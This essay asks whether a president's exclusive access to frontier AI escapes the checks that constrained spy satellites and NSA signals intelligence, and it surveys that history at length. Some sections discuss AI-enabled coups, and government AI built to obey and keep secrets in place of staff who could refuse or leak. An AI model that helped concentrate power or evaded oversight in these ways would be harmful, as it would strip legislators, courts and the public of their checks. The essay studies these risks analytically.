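# Is exclusive executive access to frontier AI different in kind from earlier classified technologies?

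## What is the disagreement, and what would settle it?

Exclusive executive access to frontier AI means that a president's staff can use an AI model that Congress, the courts and the public cannot. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those a developer has built but not released. A single such model can analyze documents, draft legal arguments, plan an operation, write software and compose a persuasive speech. This range of work can be called general-purpose cognitive labor.

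Exclusive access may last only weeks, or it may be permanent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a voluntary preview of certain new models for the government before anyone else, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), describes a lasting system for the Oval Office alone. The president would use a single interface to separate AI agents, perhaps one for each Cabinet department, that draw on classified and unclassified data. As an example, DiNapoli imagines John F. Kennedy consulting the system after hearing from his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Senators and judges would not have access to the system or its data.

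Governments have kept powerful tools to themselves before, including spy satellites, intercepted signals and nuclear weapons. American legislators and judges could not use those tools and often could not see them, but constitutional government continued. On the continuity view, frontier AI held by the executive is another secret capability, and the existing kinds of check can handle it if strengthened. On the difference view, frontier AI defeats those kinds of check, so strengthening them would not be enough. The United States is the best place to compare the two views because its branches of government are separate and the record of its past secrets is unusually full.

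### Who keeps the secrets

The US Constitution splits power among three branches. Congress passes laws, grants money, declares war and investigates the executive, and its upper house, the Senate, confirms senior officials. The president commands the armed forces, runs the agencies and can veto bills. The courts can rule that either of the others has broken the law. These checks depend on each branch being able to find out what the others are doing.

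Classification makes it harder for Congress and the courts to check the executive. Classified information is restricted to people whom the government has cleared and who need it for their work. In the United States the executive makes most of these decisions itself: presidents set the rules by executive order and agency officials apply them, with a few exceptions such as nuclear weapons design, which Congress put under a separate statute. Some congressional committees do receive secrets, but largely in briefings that the executive prepares. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) points out that Congress therefore relies on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive. In court, the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, and judges tend to defer to presidents on national security anyway. Rozenshtein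 notes exceptions, including the *Youngstown* decision of 1952, which stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and the detention cases that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A president's reliance on other people to carry out orders is a further check on presidential power, though no clause of the Constitution provides for it. Those people include nearly three million civilian employees, plus the armed forces, and they can be slow, badly informed or unwilling. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. According to a 2026 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), soldiers and civil servants have reasons to refuse an unlawful order because they have their own values and an independent duty to obey the law, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. Much of the disagreement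 is about whether this check would still constrain a president with exclusive access to frontier AI.

### Use, custody and development control

"Access" can mean three quite different things. Use means running a model, often on its developer's computers. Custody means holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Development control means directing the computing power and research that produce the next model.

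An argument that works for one of these can fail for another. One such argument is that the developer is itself a check on the government, because a company that runs a model for an agency can set terms and cut off service. The policy analyst Dean Ball gave an example in June 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He cited press reports that the National Security Agency had honored the limits that the AI company Anthropic set on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Once an agency has custody of the model, the company loses that leverage. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office of the second Trump administration, reportedly used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' emails. Meta could not refuse, as Rozenshtein notes, because anyone can download Llama 2's weights. But that also means the office's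 access was not exclusive, since any congressional staffer could have downloaded the model too.

Arguments that a lead will keep growing apply mostly to development control. An official who sees a new model a month early has an advantage that shrinks on release day. An agency with the weights keeps the model, but its copy falls behind as others train better ones. Whoever directs the research can use today's model to help build its successor. "Others will catch up" is therefore a good answer to worries about use and custody, but a much weaker one if the government runs the leading project and can hold the others back.

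Some arguments about AI and the presidency do not depend on exclusive access. Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the White House. In the one he finds most dramatic, agencies check their memos against a model of the president's preferences. This would work even if everyone had the same model, because Congress would still have no bureaucracy of three million to direct with it. Evidence that AI strengthens presidents therefore does not by itself show that exclusive access to AI does, though the literature often conflates the two claims.

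### The case for continuity

Precedent is the strongest support for the continuity view. Lincoln used the telegraph to direct a war from Washington, and later presidents gained from radio, television and computers. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, observed in a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that control over communication and information has long been a source of presidential power. He also observed that presidents since at least Roosevelt have tried to pull decisions into the White House.

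In the continuity story, a secret tool gives the executive a head start, some abuse follows, somebody exposes it, and the other branches respond. The usual example is the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. Even Rozenshtein, whose lecture is mostly a warning, credits the reforms that followed with "real constraints on executive surveillance" and credits lawyers with forcing the Supreme Court to act on detention after 2001, though both remedies came late.

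Goldsmith also had practical doubts, and cited a US attack on a boat on September 2, 2025. The commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith asked why a model trained on the president's preferences would have judged better than the defense secretary and the commander did. Rozenshtein granted that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. But he argued that the model need only follow the president better than human subordinates do, across thousands of decisions that nobody in the White House now watches.

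Goldsmith also expected delegation to survive, since a sensible president might want a model that reflects a trusted secretary of state instead. He doubted that the government was competent enough to build any of this within five years. Rozenshtein partly agreed about competence. He said that a system covering the whole government was unlikely that soon, but that it would not be hard to make a model that scores every asylum application and is tuned to approve or refuse as the president likes. He answered the question of why an elected president with law-abiding AI should count as a dictator by saying that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow the law.

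These doubts are about how fast and how far the change will go. Having them is not the same as claiming that the old checks will hold, and Goldsmith did not claim that. He accepted that automated extraction and analysis of information would help the White House control the agencies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that existing checks on government can carry over even to the most demanding level of access. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), he predicted that a government project would build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, by 2027 or 2028. He preferred this to private control because the constitution, the courts and habits such as generals refusing illegal orders have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He argued that the US military could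 already seize power, and that nobody restrains it by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. He did want more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, since Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about that project, and he suggested Senate confirmation for key officials. He argued for continuity only in the checks, and classed the technology itself with nuclear weapons rather than the internet.

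One of his own footnotes weakens his argument. In it, he wrote that a company chief with superintelligence could overthrow the government without any help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a president whose forces and agencies ran on such systems, since there would be no general left to refuse an illegal order. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of the same kind of national project, disagrees with him and argues that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". Yet it proposes mechanisms analogous to the nuclear chain of command, so it too borrows from an older secret technology.

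Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a different sort of support in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025). She argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, would be one more information technology. Like computer networks or the radio spectrum, it would have military effect only once someone connected it to hardware. She notes that people also compared earlier information technologies to nuclear weapons, and that the comparisons were misleading. She writes about relations between states and does not discuss Congress or the courts. Even if AI is a familiar kind of technology, it could still be badly controlled. By her account, states have controlled technologies of this type through informal arrangements at best, and no international agreement has ever restricted automation.

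### The case for difference

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) make the most direct argument that the checks themselves fail. They hypothesize that further progress in AI will strengthen the executive at the other branches' expense unless policy counteracts it. They write that the American system of checks dates from a different technological era and may rest on assumptions that AI will overturn.

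They then go through the assumptions. Human subordinates have careers, consciences and a fear of prosecution under the next president, but developers will by default optimize government AI for obedience. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed because someone disclosed them, but engineers will build government AI to keep secrets. Courts can order an agency to stop, but only if the action lasts long enough for a judge to consider it. An AI system that acts online may also leave no sign of which agency sent it. The underlying issue is ownership, since a government can centralize data centers and model weights far more easily than human talent, and the executive can act as one body while members of Congress must first agree with each other.

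That argument is tentative ("hypothesis", "may"), and the article is a research agenda that reports no measurements. The argument's supporters are also connected, since O'Keefe and Winter both hold senior posts at LawAI, which published Rozenshtein's lecture on its site. Agreement among these works is therefore better read as one line of thought than as several independent findings.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, puts exclusive access at the center of its argument. The authors argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around, and that AI could remove this reliance. If everybody had the strongest AI, rival groups could still keep one another in check, but they expect access to narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading projects may fall, because training costs keep rising, because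 AI that speeds up AI research may carry one project far ahead, or because a government merges the projects. Second, security rules inside each project may shut out most of the staff while exempting the people at the top. Companies were already using models internally for months before release, and if progress accelerates, a few months' lead could mean an enormous gap in capability. The analysis depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. The authors say this is far beyond what existed when they wrote, in April 2025.

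In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Anton Leicht accepts much of the historical case for continuity. Modern states have absorbed tanks, missiles, surveillance and supercomputers, and he expects them to absorb AI. But he thinks AI is new in that it can help keep other people from having it. A government with the best models could use them to watch fast followers, monitor advanced chips and pull further ahead. He also describes a bureaucratic loop that needs no advanced technology. Once the relevant information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the expertise to make policy, and outsiders cannot see enough to disagree. Although his diagnosis fits the difference view, his remedies are mostly old ones that would suit either view: legislation, civilian agencies, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators. He expects each of them to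 help a little.

Ball, who was the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, told The Cognitive Revolution that government monopolization of frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. He was about to join OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in releasing models widely. His more unusual argument is that a society works out how to handle a new technology by having many people think about it at once, and that a few busy officials deciding in secret will do it badly. If he is right, exclusive access could leave a president both freer from oversight and worse advised, a combination that neither view usually considers.

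### Degree or kind

Rozenshtein has described the change both as a difference in kind and as one of degree. In the October 2025 lecture, he said AI was producing "not incremental growth but structural transformation" of the presidency. About six weeks later, he gave Goldsmith a version he called less flashy and perhaps more convincing, that AI is the next advance in information technology, which has always strengthened presidents. He did not mind if people called that a difference in degree, as long as they agreed it was a large one. He said that to people who study executive power, even a president who is 10 percent more powerful is a very big deal.

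The concession matters less than it seems to, because both statements are about the size of the change, which doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. It is more useful to call the change a difference in kind if the old checks fail even when scaled up, and a difference in degree if scaling them up is enough.

Executive access to frontier AI differs in kind from earlier classified technologies if overseeing it requires a new sort of check, rather than more of an existing one. Suppose Congress cannot oversee military AI because its staff do not understand the technology. It can hire people who do, so the difference is one of degree, however large the gap. Now suppose Congress has always learned of abuses in some office from the people who worked there, and software has replaced those people. Stronger legal protection for whistleblowers would not help, because nobody is left to come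 forward. Congress would need a new sort of check, such as government AI that automatically reports abuses to it, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question.

A check should count as having failed only if no realistic amount of it would expose an abuse or stop one in time to matter. An occasional miss is not enough, because the old checks missed many abuses, sometimes for decades.

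### Five tests

The disagreement between the two views depends on five questions of fact. Each needs a separate answer for use, custody and development control.

1. *How many kinds of work does the tool do?* One committee can follow a tool that does one job. A model that scores asylum claims, plans cyber operations and drafts regulations falls partly under every committee and wholly under none. Breadth supports the difference view only if more committees and more staff could not cover it.

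2. *Can the executive use it inside the country, and against the other branches?* Many secret technologies pointed outward, at foreign governments. Rozenshtein imagines a White House system that answers a congressional investigation with messages tailored to each voter. That is a scenario, and what counts under this test is evidence that an administration could do such a thing, and what would stop it.

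3. *Does the lead feed itself?* A self-reinforcing advantage helps its holder to extend it faster than others catch up. Here the evidence is how much AI contributes to AI research, set against the speed of rivals, along with any sign of the blocking that Leicht fears.

4. *Does it depend on people who can refuse or leak?* Headcount alone can mislead. Rozenshtein reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis program, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. This is a hundredfold cut, and it leaves 20 potential witnesses, when one was enough for the Pentagon Papers. The check is in real trouble when the number gets to zero, or so low that a leader can pick every person for loyalty.

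5. *Can others match it, and how soon?* The catch-up rate is the speed at which others close a lead through release, leaks, copying or their own research. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves*, advised readers to assume that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind the leader and open-source models less than a year. A lead that short limits exclusive access a good deal, unless the holder can do something in those months that nobody can undo.

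Some tests matter more than others. Dependence on people comes closest to the definition, because exposure triggers the other checks. Self-reinforcement and matching together determine how long any failure would last. The old checks can still constrain a tool that is very broad and usable domestically, provided that the people who run it can talk and others soon have it too.

The KH-11, an American spy satellite that first flew in 1976 and sent its pictures down electronically, shows how the tests work. It only took photographs. It passed over the United States as well as the Soviet Union, but pictures taken from overhead give a president little hold over a senator. Designing the next satellite still took contractors and money that Congress had to approve. The system also needed many people to build it and study its pictures, and they could act as a check on the executive. One of them, the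 Navy analyst Samuel Loring Morison, gave three of the photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984 and went to prison for it. Others could also match the technology. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962, and in 1999 a private company began to sell pictures that showed objects a meter across. For more than two decades the executive had a view of the world that neither Congress nor the courts could buy anywhere, but the KH-11 was still a difference in degree on all five tests.

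## What did spy satellites and signals intelligence give presidents over the other branches?

The KH-11 belonged to a family of satellites that began in 1960 with CORONA. Spy satellites fit the usual picture of an old secret technology fairly well, since each did one job, mostly over foreign countries. Signals intelligence, the interception of messages and other electronic signals, does not fit that picture because it was also used on Americans. The Army and then the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' telegrams for almost thirty years, beginning in August 1945, and in the 1960s the NSA began searching its intercepts for the names of American dissidents.

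### What the satellites could see

CORONA satellites photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film in capsules that aircraft caught in midair. Twelve spacecraft failed and a thirteenth carried no film, but the mission of August 18, 1960 brought back 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. That was more than the entire U-2 spy plane program had produced since its flights over the Soviet Union began in 1956, according to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites.

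The first CORONA cameras could make out objects about 40 feet across. By the end of the program, in 1972, they could make out objects six feet across, according to ASPRS, a professional society for mapping from photographs. That was good enough to count bombers and missile sites, but not to recognize a person, and no photograph could show what Soviet leaders intended. Clouds hid the ground. The film also took days to come down and longer to study, so CORONA was little help in a fast-moving crisis.

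Presidents tightly controlled these tools, partly because using them was risky. Eisenhower personally approved each use of GRAB, a satellite that picked up Soviet radar signals, and each U-2 flight over Soviet territory. The fear with GRAB, according to the National Security Archive, a research organization at George Washington University, was that the Soviets would find out and interfere with American satellites.

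Secrecy about spy satellites grew after the technology worked. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson points out that in the late 1950s, anyone who followed open congressional hearings could tell that the United States was developing a photographic satellite. The Kennedy administration created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in September 1961 and made the whole program covert. President Carter admitted in October 1978 that the country had photographic spy satellites, but the Defense Department did not admit that the NRO existed until September 18, 1992.

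By then the name was already public. Press reports about the office had begun in 1971, and a Senate committee accidentally revealed the name in a report in October 1973, according to Fandom's *National Reconnaissance Office*. Officials had also been debating among themselves since 1973 whether to acknowledge the office. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2008) show that Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under Carter, concluded that the office's existence did not meet the test for classification. It stayed classified for more than a decade after he left. The executive can evidently keep information classified even when its own intelligence chief thinks it has no grounds to, and nobody outside the executive can force disclosure.

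A compartment called Talent-Keyhole kept satellite photographs from most of the government too. Even an official with a Top Secret clearance cannot see material in a compartment unless someone in charge of the program has added him or her to the access list. In Congress, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees approved the money for intelligence, and until 1976 neither house had a permanent committee whose main job was to oversee it. A president could therefore argue for a weapons budget using evidence that most legislators could not examine.

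### The missile gap

In 1960, however, the secrecy hurt the president's own party. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many American politicians came to believe that the Soviets were pulling far ahead in ICBMs, and Premier Khrushchev encouraged this belief. American intelligence had helped to start the scare. According to a 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the official estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, used the supposed missile gap in his presidential campaign against Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president.

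Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that showed a missile test range but no large missile force. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* says he knew conclusively that Kennedy was wrong but kept silent because he feared that publishing the evidence would endanger the secret flights.

The word "conclusively" is too strong, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. According to another paper in the CIA's file, written before 1963, the government did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviets had. Analysts with little hard information were still working through about six suspected sites a day, and finished their first report just before the 1960 election. The first CORONA film arrived less than three months before the election. Day concludes in *Of myths and missiles* that the film reduced the uncertainty but did not settle the question. Later satellite photographs settled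 it in 1961, when Kennedy was already president.

Protecting the U-2 is also a better explanation for the years before May 1, 1960 than for the campaign. On that day a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 and its pilot survived, so the world learned about the flights. After that, Eisenhower still had to protect CORONA, and his evidence was too incomplete to win a public argument.

In the summer of 1960, Eisenhower arranged for his opponents, John F. Kennedy and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Strategic Air Command and Allen Dulles, the CIA director. Day discusses a letter confirming that Kennedy's intelligence briefing covered the missile gap. Day leaves open whether Kennedy toned down his speeches afterward.

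Nixon lost the popular vote in 1960 by about two-tenths of a percentage point, though nobody can show that publishing a few secret photographs would have changed the result. A president who wants to win an argument with a secret picture has to publish it, which shows the target what the camera can see. By contrast, a president can deliver a speech written by a secret AI model without revealing anything about the model.

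### The office that never opened

American satellites also photographed the United States. Infowarrior's *DHS To Kill Domestic Satellite Spying*, a news story that a mailing list reposted in June 2009, reports that civilian agencies had been requesting the pictures through the Civil Applications Committee since 1974. They requested them for scientific research, hurricanes, fires and security planning for events such as the Super Bowl.

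In August 2007 the Department of Homeland Security announced a National Applications Office, which would take over these requests and add police work to them. State and local police would get spy satellite imagery for the first time. At a September 6 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Turning Spy Satellites on the Homeland*, Chairman Bennie Thompson complained that the department had chosen to make the announcement during Congress's summer recess.

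The department had planned to open the office that fall. SpaceNews reported that lawmakers held it up by demanding assurances that it would not spy on citizens. On June 4, 2009, two House Democrats, Jane Harman and Norm Dicks, introduced *H. R. 2703* (2009), a two-section bill to stop the department from spending any money on the office. Janet Napolitano, the new secretary of homeland security, canceled the office on June 23, so Congress never had to pass the bill. CBS News, in *Napolitano Kills U.S. Satellite Program*, said her decision followed a five-month review.

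This is the best of these cases for the continuity view, because ordinary checks blocked domestic surveillance with a secret tool before it began. It was also an easy case, because the executive had announced the plan and needed an appropriation for it, the presidency had since changed hands, and the intended users did not much want it. William Bratton, the Los Angeles police chief, wrote on behalf of big-city chiefs that the office was "not an issue of urgency" (Los Angeles Times, 2009). The older civilian uses continued.

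### Thirty years of telegrams

In August 1945 the Army's signals intelligence agency asked American telegraph companies to keep giving it foreign governments' messages after the war, in an unannounced program called Operation SHAMROCK. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed, provided that the attorney general personally promised to protect them from lawsuits and that the government moved at once to make the arrangement legal. This account comes from the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from the Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976.

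Defense Secretary James Forrestal renewed the assurances in 1947. He told the companies that President Truman and the attorney general approved, and that the companies would face no criminal liability, at least under that administration. Officials repeated this in 1949 but warned that they could not bind future presidents. The committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked for assurances again, and the companies kept handing over telegrams until May 1975.

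Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a Top Secret directive, and the agency took over the program. No act of Congress defined its powers. Its general counsel told the committee that no statute controlled or limited its signals intelligence. He also said that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted their international messages for foreign intelligence. No court had ever ruled on the programs, because the agency's activities had never been disclosed in open court.

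The agency said the original purpose was to get the coded telegrams of certain foreign targets. But two of the three companies, RCA Global and ITT World Communications, gave it access to nearly all the international telegrams they carried for Americans. In the later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies did not know that the agency was reading Americans' messages and passing some to other agencies, and apparently did not ask.

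### The watch list

The NSA chose which intercepted messages to read by using watch lists of words and names that its analysts looked for. In the early 1960s other agencies began to add American names, at first to follow travel to Cuba and to protect the president. On October 20, 1967, the day before a big antiwar demonstration in Washington, General William Yarborough of Army intelligence asked for anything the NSA had on foreign control of American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organizations. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented.

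Over the next six years about 1,200 American names went on this list, including about 950 from the FBI and about 180 from the Secret Service. Among them were the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy, the journalist Seymour Hersh, the actor Donald Sutherland and the women's liberation movement as a whole, according to *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents.

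In July 1969 the NSA named the program MINARET and gave it a charter, partly to hide the agency's involvement. Reports went out without serial numbers or the agency's name, under the label "For Background Use Only". The agency said it was mainly protecting its sources. The Church Committee noted that these intercepts got tighter security than other highly classified foreign intercepts, and concluded that the agency was hiding work outside its regular mission, which would mean that classification was protecting the NSA from scrutiny by Americans rather than from foreign governments.

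The program did not yield much. The agency sent out about 2,000 reports, and the committee found no evidence in them of significant foreign support for American dissidents. Most of the messages were personal or concerned rallies that were already public knowledge. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, testified that the agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States. But he also thought secrecy had greatly reduced the value of the intelligence, because so few officials could see it.

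An internal NSA history wrongly placed Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker on the MINARET watch list. The National Security Archive released the history in 2013, and Burr, who edits documents for the Archive, published a correction in 2017. The NSA's historian had confused the watch list with a separate set of name files, which codebreakers used to complete garbled names in intercepted messages. Over the years, those files came to cover about 73,000 Americans, including Church, Baker, Senator Walter Mondale and Representative Otis Pike.

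The NSA kept files on sitting senators, but the corrected evidence does not show that it sought out their messages. Without the old claim, the history of signals intelligence has no clear example of the NSA deliberately targeting Congress. The files might have shown how much it had collected on legislators, but the NSA destroyed them in October 1974. In August 1975, the official who ran them told Senate staff that his superior had ordered the destruction and that he did not know why. A month later, in a statement for his testimony, he said the files were destroyed to save space.

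A third program shows how one agency can get around a legal limit by using another agency's tools. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau suspected dealers of arranging shipments from public telephones in New York, including one in Grand Central Station. The bureau believed it could not legally tap the booths, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits instead, which exposed calls from cities across the United States. The bureau eventually gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans.

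The NSA was uneasy about showing those names to the young military operators at its listening post, who served short tours, so it asked the CIA to use career staff instead. After three months, the CIA's general counsel decided that the work might be illegal, and the CIA withdrew. The NSA stopped in June 1973 and destroyed its files on the program that summer.

### How the checks came back in the 1970s

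The Justice Department found the watch list by accident in 1973, when its lawyers asked the intelligence agencies whether they had conducted any electronic surveillance relevant to a criminal prosecution. In one case the NSA said it had, and the government dropped the case. In October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the list was of "questionable legality". Allen, who was new to the job and already had doubts, had suspended the reports by then, and he closed the program while the public still knew nothing about it.

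Public exposure required a Senate investigation. The Church Committee assigned only two staff members to investigate the NSA, including L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer who later described the work in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*. The committee's chief counsel, Schwarz (1975), estimated the agency's budget at well over $1 billion.

A presidential commission had earlier reported that the CIA's part in the drug monitoring was not aimed at Americans. Senate investigators found an internal CIA memorandum that contradicted this. Congress had needed its own investigators and access to original documents because the executive branch had investigated itself and reached the wrong conclusion.

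Allen testified in public about the watch lists on October 29, 1975. A week later Church read the facts about SHAMROCK into the record over President Ford's objection. According to Snider, it was the only time a congressional committee had voted to override a president and publish information he considered classified.

Both houses then set up permanent intelligence committees, the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, which regulated electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States and created a court that meets in secret to approve it. These reforms were substantial, but they came more than thirty years after the first telegram.

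### The file in the envelope

Those reforms came too late to affect Lyndon Johnson. In the last days of the 1968 campaign, while he was trying to start peace talks over Vietnam, he acted on a tip and ordered the FBI to tap the South Vietnamese embassy's telephones. A November 2 cable, published by DocsTeach as *FBI Cable from Walt Rostow to Richard Nixon Regarding Anna Chennault* (1968), reported that Chennault, a Republican fundraiser, had sent the South Vietnamese the message "Hold on, we are gonna win." She supported Nixon, and the message implied that they should stay away from the talks until he had won. The FBI also followed her.

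Johnson thus had secret evidence, days before an election, that the other party's campaign might be undermining American diplomacy. According to Consortium News, an outlet with strong views on the affair, he and his aides debated whether to confirm a reporter's story about it. He never confirmed it, and Nixon narrowly won.

Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow put the papers in an envelope, later called the "X envelope", to be kept shut for fifty years. The presidential library opened it in 1994, according to the LBJ Library's *Chennault Affair* (2018). David Kurlander, who has written on the case, calls the contents the first hard evidence of the wiretapping and surveillance. He also describes a note that surfaced in late 2016, in which Nixon told an aide to keep Chennault "working on" South Vietnam. DocsTeach presents it as settled that Nixon sabotaged the talks, while the library says there are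 multiple viewpoints. The note makes it hard to doubt that Nixon was involved, but it is much less certain whether the South Vietnamese would have joined the talks without his encouragement to stay out.

Although the wiretap was on a foreign embassy, it revealed the private dealings of the president's political opponents to him. Only his own judgment kept him from using them. No committee or judge had a say, because none of them knew. This was the second time in eight years that a president had withheld secret intelligence that might have helped his party win the White House, but two examples of restraint are not much of a safeguard.

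### The surveillance program after 2001

President George W. Bush secretly bypassed FISA in October 2001, when the law had been in force for 23 years. He authorized the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if there was reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The same document authorized other activities that the government did not describe publicly, and Bush renewed it about every 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, was the fullest official account published at the time.

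On October 25, 2001, White House officials and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed the senior Democrat and Republican on each congressional intelligence committee about the agency's warrantless surveillance program. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007, but only 17 took place before the press exposed the program in December 2005. From January 2002 until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court who knew about the program.

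The members who knew could do very little about it, because changing the law or cutting off the money required the votes of colleagues who were not allowed to know why. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand in July 2003 that he could not evaluate the program because he could not consult staff or lawyers. Hayden later said that nobody in the briefings had ever suggested that the NSA stop. That may be true, but the members were not well placed to suggest it when they could not take advice or check what they were told.

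The secrecy was almost as tight inside the Justice Department. One lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions alone, without his superior's knowledge. Yoo argued that FISA did not apply to wartime operations. He did not mention the act's wartime clause, which allows interception without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. Nor did he discuss *Youngstown*, the steel mills decision that is the leading case on the limits of presidential power. When Yoo left in 2003, two other lawyers got access and saw the problems. One was Jack Goldsmith, the scholar who later questioned Rozenshtein about AI.

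In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the surveillance program, so the White House called eight congressional leaders to an emergency meeting on March 10. It did not invite anyone from the department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, recorded a consensus that the program should continue. Three of the Democrats present, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, later disputed this. The Offices of Inspectors General did not interview the leaders, so the official account rests largely on Gonzales's notes and testimony. Whether or not the leaders agreed, the secret briefing let the White House say that Congress had, and the members could not publicly contradict it until years later.

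Bush renewed the program the next day on his own lawyer's signature. The renewal document asserted that his powers as commander in chief displaced FISA. Goldsmith, acting attorney general James Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. Comey believed that much of his staff would have left too. On March 17 Bush changed some of the activities and ended others. Within a week, people inside the executive branch had forced changes that the briefed members of Congress had not managed to get in more than two years. But the public did not hear of it, and the warrantless wiretapping continued.

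*The New York Times* exposed that part on December 16, 2005. By early 2007 the administration had brought it under the special court's orders. Congress then changed the law, temporarily in 2007 and more lastingly in July 2008. According to the inspectors general, the 2008 act gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than the president had claimed in the part of the program he acknowledged. The act restored a role for the court and required the inspectors general's review. It also legalized, from then on, much of what Bush had done in secret.

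Other parts, including the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, took longer to come out. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed the bulk collection, and Congress ended it in 2015. In *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight*, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out its parallel with SHAMROCK and MINARET, practices that people thought the country had repudiated for good. Even the inspectors general's classified report became public only in part, after the *Times* sued for it, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General acknowledged when it announced the release.

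### How long exposure took

| Case | First use | Exposure | Delay | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA and the NRO | 1960–61 | Press reports from 1971; official admissions in 1978 and 1992 | 10 to 31 years | Reporters, a Senate committee by mistake, then the executive | Release of CORONA's pictures from 1995 |
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | November 1975 | 30 years | Church Committee | Intelligence committees; FISA |
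| Watch list of dissidents | October 1967 | October 1975 | 8 years | Justice Department lawyers internally, then the Church Committee | Closure in 1973; the same reforms |
| Chennault surveillance | October 1968 | 1994 | About 26 years | Johnson's presidential library | No reform specific to the case |
| Warrantless interception | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | *The New York Times* | Court orders; the laws of 2007 and 2008 |
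| National Applications Office | Never opened | August 2007 | None | The department that planned it | Cancellation in 2009 |

The delays for the three large surveillance programs get shorter, from 30 years to 8 to 4. The reforms of the 1970s may have sped up disclosure, but three cases are too few to establish that, and the telephone records took longer than four years to come out fully. The sample is also biased in a way that no research can fix, because it leaves out secrets that nobody exposed. This bias weakens the continuity view more than the difference view, because the continuity view relies more on the history of exposed secrets.

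These cases also limit what the second of the five tests, use at home and against the other branches, can prove. If AI lets a president's staff search Americans' messages, that alone will not make it different in kind, since the NSA did the same with paper telegrams. The older checks eventually worked against the NSA, in nearly every case because a person asked an awkward question or talked to a reporter. It would therefore matter a great deal if AI replaced those people.

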